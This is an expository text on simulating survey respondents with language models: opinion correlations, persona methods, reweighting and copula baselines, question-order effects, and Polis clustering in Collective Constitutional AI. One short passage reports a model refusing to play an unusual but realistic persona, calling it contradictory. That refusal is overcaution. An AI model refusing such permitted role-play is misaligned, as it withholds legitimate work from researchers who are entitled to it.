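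| Source of answers | Variation explained by party | Correlation within a party | Overall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Independent draws from the national splits | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Independent draws from each party's splits | 3% | 0 | 0.03 |
| Personas for whom party explains 7.6 times as much | 23% | 0 | 0.23 |

Drawing each answer independently loses all of the correlation between opinions, both the small part that party creates and the rest. Drawing from the correct splits for each party restores only the part that party creates. Bang and colleagues tested a sampler of this kind, without a language model, and found that opinions in different policy areas were about half as correlated as among humans. Their measure ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, so chance keeps it above zero even when opinions are unrelated.

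A persona simulation that asks each question separately also lacks links between opinions among people with identical descriptions. But the overall correlations will still be too high if the model exaggerates enough how much the description affects people's opinions. Other labels, such as ideology and religion, can raise the correlations further than the table shows.

These two errors can also cancel out in the overall correlation. If party explained 15% of the variation in each answer and nothing else linked the answers, the overall correlation would be 0.15, the same as among real people. But the simulated parties would disagree with each other far too much, and answers within each party would be uncorrelated. Researchers therefore need to check correlations within each group as well as overall.

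Models may exaggerate the effect of labels partly because people tend to mention their politics or religion when it bears on what they are about to write. A sentence that begins "as a conservative" usually introduces a conservative opinion. Chen and colleagues think that the models map each profile to a stereotyped typical answer. That would raise *η*² even if those answers were right, because it removes the variation within each group. But the models also exaggerated the differences between groups. In Sonnet's answers, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one.

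Demographic labels can also have too little influence. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) describes models that, on half of the questions tested, agreed with the survey question whatever the person's demographics. An answer that never varies can't be correlated with anything. A simulated public can therefore be unanimous on some questions and show exaggerated differences between groups on others.

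### Simulated philosophers

Professional philosophers are a useful test because they disagree about a lot, and their disagreements don't follow a single left–right scale. For *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms and where they took their doctorates. They then had seven models answer 100 philosophical questions as each philosopher.

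The philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much on each question as the models' answers did. The six largest principal components accounted for 22% of the variation in the philosophers' answers and 28% to 34% in the models', so the simulated disagreement had fewer dimensions. The models also tended to group questions by subject. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, for example, the main dimension consisted largely of questions about consciousness and arguments for God, while the philosophers' main dimension combined questions from logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind.

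Some of this came from overstating how much specialists differ from other philosophers. In a larger survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models, the average difference was 69 points. In four models, specialists in the philosophy of biology were also about 43 points more likely on average to think that personal identity is biological, although the larger survey found no significant difference. Shi and Haupt's sample had fewer than five specialists in each of these fields, so the larger survey is the better evidence.

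Some of the strong associations were correct. In the larger survey, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted theism, far more than other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced this with a correlation of 0.88. The models seem to have applied the same kind of reasoning to specialisms where it doesn't hold. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports similar false patterns in simulated respondents, who showed one attitude acting through another on four of seven paths where human data showed no such effect.

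Shi and Haupt also found that the models' correlations between individual questions barely agreed with the philosophers', with values no higher than about 0.16. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the philosophers had left 81% of the questions unanswered. If they had skipped them at random, only about ten people would have answered both questions in a typical pair. Correlations based on so few people are mostly noise, so even a perfect simulator would match them poorly.

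Shi and Haupt further trained a small Llama model to prefer the positions philosophers gave in a 2009 survey over the opposite ones. The overall range of its correlations became much closer to the human range, but the trained model gave every simulated philosopher the same answer on 15 questions.

### Predicting a link and producing it

The best evidence that models can predict which opinions go together comes from Ma and Powell, who used the survey in which 376 Americans rated 64 statements. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a person's rating of one statement and had it predict that person's rating of another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible first rating, using 20,160 prompts, and calculated a predicted correlation for each pair.

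GPT-4o's predicted correlations agreed closely with the human ones, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two sets. The figure was still 0.77 for pairs of statements with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o wasn't just matching similar wording. It also predicted individuals' ratings fairly well. Given a person's ratings of the eight statements most similar to the target, it chose the exact rating out of five in 45.2% of cases, compared with 49.6% for a statistical model trained on the survey itself and 29.4% for chance.

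However, GPT-4o's correlations were far too extreme. Most human correlations were moderate, but the predicted ones clustered near −1 and 1. This is partly a result of Ma and Powell's method, which used only five predictions for each pair of statements, one for each possible first rating. Suppose that, as the first rating rises from 1 to 5, the model predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 for the other statement. These predictions cautiously avoid both ends of the scale, yet the correlation is 0.95. Real people's ratings would be scattered widely around such predictions, and a single best guess leaves out that scatter.

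The same thing can happen even when a model has perfect knowledge. When two evenly divided yes-or-no questions have a correlation of 0.15, as in the earlier example, the best guess at one answer from the other is right 57.5% of the time. To do that well, a model must answer "yes" to the second question for everyone who said "yes" to the first, and "no" for everyone who said "no", which makes the two opinions perfectly correlated in its answers.

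To produce a realistic population, the model would have to answer "yes" for only 57.5% of the first group and 42.5% of the second. Its accuracy in predicting individuals would then fall to about 51%, but the correlation would be 0.15. Predicting one person's opinion and simulating a realistic public therefore require different answers based on the same knowledge.

The agreement of 0.80 is also compatible with large errors in the size of the correlations. If a model's correlations were all a third the size of the human ones, the two sets would still agree perfectly by this measure. Ma and Powell's findings therefore don't contradict those of Bang and colleagues, since models can be good at ranking links from negative to positive and still make most of them much too strong.

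How researchers prompt a model also seems to affect how well it reproduces the links between opinions. In Shi and Haupt's study, the agreement between GPT-4o's correlations and the philosophers' was less than 0.1, while the agreement in Ma and Powell's study was 0.80. Noise in the philosophers' data and the unfamiliar subject probably explain some of the gap. But Ma and Powell also gave GPT-4o one of a person's opinions and asked for another, which directly tests whether it knows the link. Shi and Haupt gave it a professional profile and had it infer each opinion from that.

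A company designing a survey could use this knowledge by having a model rank pairs of questions by how closely people's answers are likely to be linked. It could then ask the same respondents both questions in the highest-ranked pairs. Using the model's simulated respondents to estimate how many people hold each combination of opinions would be much riskier.

### Unusual combinations of views

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested whether putting an unusual opinion in the prompt keeps a model from relying on stereotypes. They call a persona "incongruous" if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a political liberal who supports higher military spending.

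In a Pew survey that Liu and colleagues analysed, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A simulation without such people would leave out a large part of the public.

Liu and colleagues gave seven models personas that each combined a demographic label with an opinion, and had the models write statements the persona would agree with. GPT-4 then judged which side of the issue each statement supported, and its judgments agreed well with those of humans on a sample of 1,200 statements. The table gives the average percentage of statements that supported the persona's opinion.

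| Type of persona | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average difference was 9.7 percentage points, and it was largest for politics. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best of the seven at following political personas, expressed the requested opinion every time for usual combinations but only 83.5% of the time for unusual ones. In the other cases it often gave the stereotypical opinion, although the prompt specified the opposite. Models trained on human ratings of their replies followed personas better overall, but expressed a narrower range of views for each one.

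The models in this test are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably. The test was also easier in one respect than a typical simulation, because the prompt stated the opinion that the model had to express. Typically, the prompt describes a person and the model has to work out their opinions. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* found that models struggled with this when a person's traits, such as sex and education, suggested different opinions.

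In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) tried training three small open models to handle unusual personas, using Pew surveys on seven subjects. Their method stores a summary of the persona and corrects it over several turns of simulated conversation to keep it close to the person's real answers. Average accuracy was 27% to 29% with ordinary prompting and 38% to 41% with their method.

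The improvement varied by topic. On politics, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 48.4%, but on religion it fell slightly, from 19.2% to 18.5%. All three models had scored exactly 13.8% on politics before training, which suggests that they may have been giving much the same answers regardless of the persona. If so, some of the gain could come from learning to use the persona at all, rather than from learning to handle unusual combinations of views. The averages also include people with ordinary combinations. An accuracy of about 40% means that most individual answers are still wrong.

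Some models won't play an unusual persona. In tests for *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a model declined to play a neurotic and disagreeable accountant on the grounds that the combination was contradictory. The researchers had deliberately kept such profiles because accountants like this exist.

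## Generating complete respondents instead of separate answers

A simulator can keep each person's answers together by generating whole questionnaires. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna allows a rough test of how much this helps, because it can work either as an ordinary text generator, which answers every question in one reply so that later answers can depend on earlier ones, or as a "decision model", which returns a separate set of probabilities for each question. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared both versions with 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 survey questions about their work. The two versions matched each question's split about equally well, but the generator came closer to the human pattern of correlations between questions (0.57, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.34). The versions received different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

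Prompted models often link opinions too tightly, even when they write all of a respondent's answers in one reply. Researchers have tried to correct this by training models on real questionnaires and by giving personas lasting disagreements with their party. They have also found that statistical models with no knowledge of language are hard to beat.

### Training on whole questionnaires

FullRespondent-LLM, which Huang and colleagues introduced in September 2026, builds simulated respondents in three stages:

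1. *Predicting the splits.* A language model learns from single answers. Given a person's background and one question, it estimates the probability of each answer. Averaging these probabilities over the people in a group, such as young women in one country, gives the group's predicted split.
2. *Generating questionnaires.* Another language model learns from real people's complete questionnaires. It predicts each answer from the person's background and their answers so far, with the questions in random order. It then writes 16 candidate questionnaires for each person to be simulated.
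3. *Reweighting.* Software gives some candidates more weight and others less until the splits match those predicted in the first stage. It then draws the final respondents from the weighted pool.

Huang and colleagues handled each question's split separately from the correlations between answers because training on questionnaires tends to improve one while worsening the other. A simpler version, which answered questions in a fixed order and based each answer on the earlier ones, matched the splits worse than single-question training did in 11 of 12 tests.

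The reweighting changes the candidates as little as possible. Write *P*(*y*) for the share of candidates with profile *y*, *a* for the target splits, and 𝒞(*a*) for the set of all joint distributions with those splits. The result is

$$Q_a=\arg\min_{Q\in\mathcal{C}(a)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

The quantity *D*, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *Q* equals *P* and grows as the two move apart. The solution has a simple form:

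$$Q_a(y)=P(y)\prod_j w_j(y_j).$$

Each answer option has one weight *w*, and a questionnaire's total weight is the product of the weights for its answers. No weight applies to a particular combination of answers, so the correlations between answers have to come from the candidate questionnaires.

### Reweighting the imaginary town

Suppose the candidates have the same profiles as the 100 residents of the imaginary town, where half want more car-free streets and half want more expensive parking, but the predicted splits are 60% in favour of the streets and 50% in favour of the parking charge. A method called *iterative proportional fitting* finds weights for the candidates by correcting one question at a time. It first multiplies the weight of everyone who said "yes" to the streets by 1.2 and the weight of everyone who said "no" by 0.8. This changes the parking split, so the method corrects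 parking, then streets again, and continues until both splits match the predictions.

| Step | Yes-yes | Yes-no | No-yes | No-no | "Yes" on streets | "Yes" on parking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
| Correct streets | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 | 60 | 58 |
| Correct parking | 46.6 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 42.9 | 53.7 | 50 |
| Correct streets again | 52.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 37.0 | 60 | 55.0 |
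| Final result | 48.1 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 38.1 | 60 | 50 |

The *odds ratio* stays the same throughout. Among candidates who want more car-free streets, the odds of also wanting more expensive parking are 45 to 5, or 9. Among the others, they are 5 to 45, or one ninth. Dividing 9 by one ninth gives an odds ratio of 81. In the final result, the odds are about 4 and 0.05, and their ratio is still 81. The correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.74 because it depends on each question's split as well as on how strongly the two answers are linked.

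Changing individual answers would weaken the link much more. If a programmer reached 60% by switching ten randomly chosen "no" answers on streets to "yes", the expected counts would be 46, 14, 4 and 36. The odds ratio would be only about 30, because most of the switches would turn no-no residents into yes-no residents.

### What reweighting can and cannot correct

Huang and colleagues show that the remaining error has two parts. Write *T* for the real joint distribution and *Q*ₜ for what reweighting would produce if the predicted splits were exactly right. Then

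$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,Q_a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(T\,\|\,Q_t)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\,\|\,Q_a).$$

The first term on the right is the error in the links, and the second is the error from wrong splits. The formula assumes that the questionnaire model gives every real profile some chance of appearing.

Better splits can't reduce the error in the links between answers. If the candidates for the original town had independent answers, reweighting them to the correct splits would leave the answers independent and the error at 0.53 bits. Reweighting to the correct splits would recover the town exactly if the candidates had the correct odds ratio but the wrong splits. Reweighting can also increase the error when the predicted splits are less accurate than the candidates' own.

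A small pool of candidates may also lack some answers entirely, and weighting the candidates can't add them. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, the largest error in matching a target share fell from about 20 percentage points with one candidate per person to about 0.1 points with 16.

### Accuracy in new countries and on new questions

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 21 questions about personal values from the European Social Survey. In one test, they trained models on data from 28,268 people and then simulated 7,312 people from countries not in the training data. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The errors are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are zero when the simulated and human distributions match.

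| Method | Splits | Combinations of answers about one value | Combinations of answers about two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on surveys | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.366 |
| Training on single questions | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.142 |
| Training on questionnaires in a fixed order | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.081 |

Generating complete respondents and training on single questions match each question's split equally well, but single-question training has about four times the error on combinations of answers.

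However, the combinations in the middle column involve only two or three questions about the same value, such as security. When Huang and colleagues combined questions about two values, both errors rose, and the error of single-question training was less than twice the method's. Some of the rise is probably sampling noise, since four questions with six options each allow 1,296 combinations. But the narrower gap suggests that the method is better at reproducing links within a subject than links between subjects, such as the tendency of people on the left about taxes to be on the left about immigration too.

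The advantage was even smaller when both the countries and the questions were new. The two methods had equal errors on splits (0.038), and their errors on combinations of answers about one value were 0.045 and 0.061.

Training with linked answers from 1,000 people also helped. For new questions in familiar countries, FullRespondent-LLM had an error of 0.022 on combinations, compared with 0.042 for single-question training on the same people. With all 28,268 people, its error was 0.021. The test populations differed in size, but the extra respondents seem to have mainly improved the splits, where the error fell from 0.054 to 0.024. A company with a modest budget might learn a lot by asking 1,000 people a complete set of questions.

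Huang and colleagues also used simulated shoppers to choose a price and order stock. This decision depends on how purchase frequency and spending are related, since demand at a high price comes only from people who both buy often and spend a lot each time. At one price, the untrained model predicted 1.2 purchases per person each month, but the survey implied 0.3. Choices based on FullRespondent-LLM had the highest estimated profit, but the test group had only 97 people, and the lead over the model trained in a fixed order was within the margin of error.

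### Giving a persona one real opinion

Developers without complete questionnaires can instead add a real respondent's answer to a persona's description. Chuang and colleagues tried this with the survey that produced their nine bundles of beliefs. They gave ChatGPT each respondent's demographic traits and one of that person's opinions, then asked it to predict the person's other opinions on a scale from −3 to 3.

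With demographic traits alone, the average error was 1.70 points. Adding an opinion from the same bundle reduced it to 1.34, while an opinion from a different bundle left it almost unchanged at 1.67. The improvement was largest for supernatural beliefs, where the error fell from 2.58 to 1.26. On partisan subjects it fell only from 1.41 to 1.34. A persona therefore needs a real opinion for each bundle a simulation covers, and someone has to collect those opinions from the same people.

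### Personas with lasting disagreements

Bang and colleagues designed *Latent-Predisposition Personas* for developers who have no individual answers from the population they want to simulate. The method starts with a person's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and adds three further characteristics invented at random.

*Political engagement* is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. *Values* are ratings of how much the persona cares about tradition, self-direction, security, benevolence, achievement and universalism. These values give opinions on different issues a common basis other than party. *Deviations* describe how the persona's views in each policy area differ from those of people with similar politics. Following Converse, Bang and colleagues made deviations more common among less engaged personas. The shares below follow from the cut-offs they chose.

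| Engagement | No stated deviation, or "about the same" | "Somewhat" more liberal or conservative | "Noticeably" more liberal or conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| Low | 19% | 34% | 47% |

One of the resulting personas is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. Compared with similar people, he is noticeably more liberal on banking, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and somewhat more conservative on climate. His description includes these deviations for every question, so he keeps the same unusual views throughout the survey.

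The next step, *sharpening*, makes the persona's answers more consistent. If the model gives answer *k* a probability *p*(*k*), sharpening replaces it with

$$\tilde p(k)\propto p(k)^{1/\tau}, \qquad \tau=0.15.$$

For example, a persona with a 60% chance of saying "yes" would give different answers 48% of the time if asked the same question twice. Sharpening raises the 60% to about 94%, which lowers the chance of different answers to about 12%.

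*Calibration* then moves answers up or down the scale until the simulated population matches published percentages, preferably for each party separately. It does not reverse the personas' order, so if persona A favoured a tax more than persona B did, A will not end up favouring it less than B.

The method needs no individual answers once its settings are fixed, but Bang and colleagues used individual answers from one survey to choose those settings. They then applied the same settings to two other surveys and a different model, changing only the names of the policy areas.

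### Why randomness is a false remedy

Making a persona's answers more random weakens the links between its opinions only by making each answer less reliable. If the reliability of every answer falls by half, so does every correlation. A population whose correlations were twice as strong as they should be would then seem realistic, but its members would often give different answers if asked the same questions again.

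Bang and colleagues therefore measured both the correlations and the test–retest reliability, meaning how well a persona's answers on one occasion predict its answers on another. Personas run on Qwen3.8-27B with a higher temperature or another common remedy were only 33% to 59% as reliable as humans. The table compares some of the methods on the same survey, after calibration to each party's published percentages.

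| Simulated population (Qwen) | Error in correlations | Reliability, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Demographic personas | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| Demographic personas, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 |
| Demographic personas, sharpened | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| Latent-Predisposition Personas | 1.68 | 0.95 |

Of the remedies, a higher temperature improves the correlations most. But sharpening the demographic personas until they are about as reliable as people raises their error to 2.54, because most of them settle on their party's usual answers. The personas with invented deviations are just as consistent and have a much lower error. They moved to the other side of the scale on 7.4% of repeated questions, close to the 8.1% for real people.

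At 90% of human reliability, Latent-Predisposition Personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys, although its lead in one was small enough to be due to chance. When Bang and colleagues replaced the political characteristics with hobbies and daily routines, the error on Qwen rose from 1.68 to 2.10, so longer descriptions alone don't explain the improvement.

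The remedy has serious limits. The deviations affect only the policy areas that the prompt names. When Bang and colleagues left veterans' care and taxes out of the prompt, opinions on those subjects correlated with the rest about as strongly as they did for ordinary personas. With the model Gemma, the personas were too stable and changed sides on only 0.4% of questions. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method did worse than the best alternative after calibration by party, because the model applied each deviation to every question in a policy area.

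The personas also overreact to messages. In a real experiment, news-style messages moved people's opinions on their subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Ordinary personas run on Qwen moved by 0.64, and Latent-Predisposition Personas by 0.39 to 0.48. A simulation with more realistic correlations may therefore still fail to predict how the public will respond to a campaign.

### A statistical model as the baseline

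A *Gaussian copula* generates complete respondents without a language model. For each simulated person, it draws one number per question from bell curves that are correlated with one another. It then cuts each bell curve into sections, one for each answer, so that every answer has the right share of the population. In symbols,

$$z\sim N(0,R), \qquad y_j=F_j^{-1}\big(\Phi(z_j)\big),$$

where *R* contains the correlations between the bell curves, *Φ* is the cumulative bell curve, and *Fⱼ* is the cumulative split on question *j*.

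A researcher can simulate the imaginary town with only two bell curves, one for each question, each cut in the middle to separate "yes" from "no". If the correlation between the curves is about 0.95, 45% of simulated residents answer "yes" to both questions. The researcher could move one cut to change that question's split without changing the correlation between the curves.

The model learns only each question's split and the links between pairs of questions, so it would miss any pattern that appears only across three or more answers. It also needs data on every pair of questions, and a survey with 68 questions has 2,278 pairs.

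*Plausible but Not Valid*, an audit from August 2026, used a copula to measure how much language models add. The audit gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of the Lithuanian employees, including their age, education, job and experience of change at work. It scored the simulated answers from 0 to 1 on five components: the splits, the pattern of correlations, the internal consistency of a scale, differences between demographic groups, and whether attitudes to change were linked to performance through engagement with work.

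The best model scored 0.81. A copula fitted to the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89. The copula was fitted to answers from the same workforce, while the language models were given only profiles. The copula also had an unfair advantage, because its 163 employees were among the 263 whose answers served as the standard.

In an October follow-up to the audit with 47 language models, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė removed this advantage by comparing every source only with the 100 employees.

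| Source of answers | Compared with all 263 employees | Compared with the 100 employees only |
|---|---|---|
| Real answers of the 100 employees | 0.89 | |
| Another 100 real employees | | 0.79 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Best language model | 0.81 | 0.84 |

On the fairer comparison, the best language model did better than both the copula and a second sample of real people. This doesn't show that its respondents were more realistic than real people. With 100 people, some components of the score vary a lot between real samples. The correlation component also compares only the pattern of the correlations, so a model isn't penalized for making all of them too strong.

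In the August audit, the language models' answers were still easy to recognize. A classifier shown one real and one simulated respondent would identify the simulated one about 99% of the time for a typical language model. It could not distinguish a copula's respondents from real ones, although the copula in this test had been fitted to all 263 people.

Newer language models did not do better. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines. The newest release scored clearly lower than an earlier one in five of the lines and clearly higher in none.

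Generating more simulated people doesn't make up for unrealistic ones either. Kumagae and Kaneko generated 10,000 respondents for each group of 100 real people in part of the World Values Survey. When each answer was drawn independently from the human splits, 10,000 respondents covered the range of real profiles about as well as another 100 people would. The three language models they tested at this size covered less of the range, and the trend suggested that they would need at least 500,000 respondents per group to match it.

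### What a language model adds to linked answers

A company may not need a language model if it has linked answers from the right population and wants to know about only those questions. It can draw real questionnaires at random, which preserves every link in the data, including those among three or more answers. If the sample contains too few young people or too many enthusiasts, the company can correct the splits with iterative proportional fitting, which survey researchers have used since the 1940s. If it wants new profiles instead of copies of real ones, it can generate them with a copula.

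A language model doesn't necessarily make better use of people's backgrounds either. In the Lithuanian survey, the profiles were weak predictors of a person's answers. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used them in a conventional statistical model, its predictions of individual answers improved on the overall splits by only 1%. A language model can't extract information that a profile doesn't contain, so its simulated individuals will mostly reflect its general expectations about such people.

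Language models have a clearer advantage when the question is new. A copula can be fitted only to questions people have already answered, whereas a language model can use the wording of a new one. FullRespondent-LLM's results on new questions are therefore better evidence for using a language model than its larger gains in new countries. For familiar questions in a new country, a researcher could combine a copula fitted to other countries with predicted splits for the new one. Huang and colleagues compared their method only with other language models, so it is unclear how well this simpler approach would have done.

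Bang and colleagues tested the language model's contribution more directly. Instead of describing their invented deviations in the prompt, they used them in a formula that shifted the probabilities of ordinary personas' answers. At 90% of human reliability, the error on Qwen was 1.74, close to the full method's 1.65, but on Gemma it was 2.46, compared with 1.70 for the full method. Having the model read the description therefore made little difference on Qwen but reduced the error substantially on Gemma.

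### Whether the order of questions matters

Methods that build a profile one answer at a time can produce a different population when the order of the questions changes. In the tests described earlier, which Wu and Xiao published in November 2026, reversing the order of two answers moved 11.9% of simulated people to different profiles for questions about race and 8.8% for questions about finances.

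These figures guarantee a minimum error even before anyone compares the simulations with real people. Write *P* and *Q* for the joint distributions that the two orders produce, *H* for the human one, and *d* for the share of people who would have to change profile to turn one distribution into another. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(P,Q)\le d(P,H)+d(H,Q),$$

so at least one of the two simulations must be wrong by half the distance between them or more. That is at least 6.0% for race and 4.4% for finances.

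The actual errors were much larger. In the race questions, one order placed 30.7% of people in the wrong profile and the other 24.2%. Predicting each of the last two answers from the first alone gave an error of 23.1%. Letting the model use its own earlier answers made the simulation slightly worse or much worse, depending on the order. In the finance questions, it reduced the error from 15.3% to 13.5%, but only 16.1% of simulated people had both credit-card debt and a car loan, compared with 28.0% of real respondents.

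Some of the model's estimates of how answers are linked were badly wrong. It predicted that only 16% of men who described themselves as having traditional values would consider men and women similar in workplace abilities, but 56% did in the survey. A sequential simulation that starts from such an estimate passes the error on to later answers. Wu and Xiao tested only one model, Jev, on yes-or-no questions they selected themselves, so these results don't show how common such errors are.

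Kumagae and Kaneko normally included up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers in each prompt. When they included all of them, the range of simulated profiles became more realistic for all six models on both surveys, but it was never as realistic as the range a copula produced.

The order in which questions are asked also affects real people's answers. For example, a question about crime may change how someone answers the next question about policing. But a simulator of a completed survey is meant to reproduce one fixed set of recorded answers, so the order in which it fills them in should make no difference.

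A researcher who wants to simulate people's reactions to question order needs a different test. Human populations tend to follow the *QQ equality*, a rule that the share of people who answer "yes" to one of two questions and "no" to the other is the same whichever question comes first. In the imaginary town, asking about parking first might lead some residents to answer "no" to both questions instead of "yes" to both, but about 10% would still give mixed answers. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) proposes checking whether language models follow the same rule.

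FullRespondent-LLM reduces its dependence on any one order by shuffling the questions for every candidate. This averages over the contradictions between orders but doesn't remove them. If the model links two opinions too closely in one order and too loosely in another, the average may be about right, or it may be wrong in a way nobody would notice without human data.

### The data each method needs

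| Method | Individual answers | Other information | Where the links come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | Linked answers to every pair of questions | None | Correlations in the data |
| FullRespondent-LLM | Complete questionnaires, possibly from other countries or about other questions | Backgrounds of the people to simulate | Patterns learned from whole questionnaires |
| Persona with a real opinion | At least one answer per person for each bundle of beliefs | Each person's background | The language model's expectations |
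| Latent-Predisposition Personas | None after the settings are chosen | Backgrounds, published splits (preferably by party), and a list of policy areas | Invented values and deviations, interpreted by the language model |
| Answering in sequence without further training | None, though a known split for the first question helps | A description of the population | The language model's expectations |

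Data from public consultations may not meet the stricter requirements. In Collective Constitutional AI, too few participants voted on the same pairs of statements to estimate most of a copula's correlations reliably. Complete questionnaires are rarer still. Methods that learn from linked answers can't be used directly if a developer no longer knows which votes came from the same participant, and recovering viewpoints from such data is a separate problem.

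Published splits are much easier to obtain than linked answers, but a developer cannot use them to check whether invented deviations resemble the public's. Bang and colleagues could choose suitable settings only because they had linked answers from one survey. All three of their surveys came from the United States, where opinion divides strongly by party. A developer simulating a country with six parties, or opinions about chatbots that no party has taken up, would need new linked answers to check whether the same settings work.

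## Modelling opinion groups and mixtures of viewpoints

A company that writes rules for a chatbot may find a few groups with distinct outlooks easier to work with than thousands of simulated respondents, because it could look for rules that every group accepts or train a separate model for each group. US political opinion looks more like a broad spread than a set of separate camps, but groups can still summarize it usefully. The difficulty is making sure that the groups reflect views that real people hold, which depends largely on whether the data show which answers came from the same person.

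### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis, the platform behind Collective Constitutional AI, stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns this table into groups:

1. *Coding.* "Agree" becomes 1, "disagree" becomes −1 and "pass" becomes 0. The software drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
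2. *Filling gaps.* Each missing vote gets the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement.
3. *Reducing dimensions.* Principal component analysis finds the two weighted sums of votes that vary most, and these give each participant a position on a flat map.
4. *Correcting positions.* The filled-in averages pull people who voted rarely towards the centre. The software therefore multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*Cₚ*), where *C* is the number of statements and *Cₚ* is the number that person voted on.
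5. *Clustering.* K-means sorts the participants into two, three, four and five groups. The software keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which is high when people are much closer to their own group than to the next one.

The table below shows these steps for six people and four statements about a chatbot. Polis would drop people with so few votes, but the arithmetic is the same. Numbers in brackets are filled-in averages, and the last column gives each person's corrected position on the first dimension.

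| Participant | Refuse legal questions | Add medical warnings | Make jokes | Admit uncertainty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1 | (0) | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | (0.2) | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1.6 |
| 5 | −1 | (0) | 1 | 1 | −1.2 |
| 6 | (0.2) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1.6 |

The first dimension accounts for 67% of the variation. It separates people who want a cautious chatbot from people who want a relaxed one, and k-means would put participants 1 to 3 in one group and 4 to 6 in the other.

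### The group-informed consensus score

Polis then scores each statement by how well it does in every group. For group *g* and statement *c*, write *A* for the number of "agree" votes and *N* for all votes, including passes. The score is

$$\text{consensus}(c)=\prod_{g}\frac{1+A(g,c)}{2+N(g,c)}.$$

The added 1 and 2 start each group's estimate at one half and keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. In the example, all three cautious participants and two of the three relaxed ones want the chatbot to admit uncertainty, so that proposal scores 4/5 × 3/5 = 0.48. Refusing legal questions scores 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.20, because both relaxed participants who voted on it disagreed.

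The multiplication gives a small group as much influence as a large one. Suppose that one group has 100 members, the other has 20, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | "Agree" in the group of 100 | "Agree" in the group of 20 | Overall agreement | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90 | 8 | 82% | 0.36 |
| Statement 2 | 78 | 16 | 78% | 0.60 |

Statement 2 has fewer supporters but a much higher score. However, the score protects a minority only if the software has recognized it as a group. If the 22 people who don't support statement 1 were spread evenly, with 18 in the large group and 4 in the small one, that statement's score would be 0.63 with the same overall support.

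One practical use came in 2015, when the organizers of vTaiwan, a public process for drafting regulations in Taiwan, used Polis to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber. After filtering, the data covered 1,238 people and 98 statements. The participants formed one group for Uber and one against it, and the dimension that divided them accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, compared with 6.2% for the next. But both groups supported compulsory liability insurance. Small and colleagues also report that agreement depended on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve.

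### What happened to the differences in Collective Constitutional AI

Polis also found two groups in Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project published in 2023 and 2024. Consensus scores for the 275 statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 and averaged 0.64. Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it used to train its models, contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. The resulting cutoff of 0.723 had no special meaning. They merged similar statements by hand, and the final text had 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023).

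That text omitted the groups' main differences. Huang and colleagues left out two statements because the two groups did not agree on them. One would have had the AI put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other would have had it put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. The resulting text listed common ground but contained no guidance on how the model should handle that conflict.

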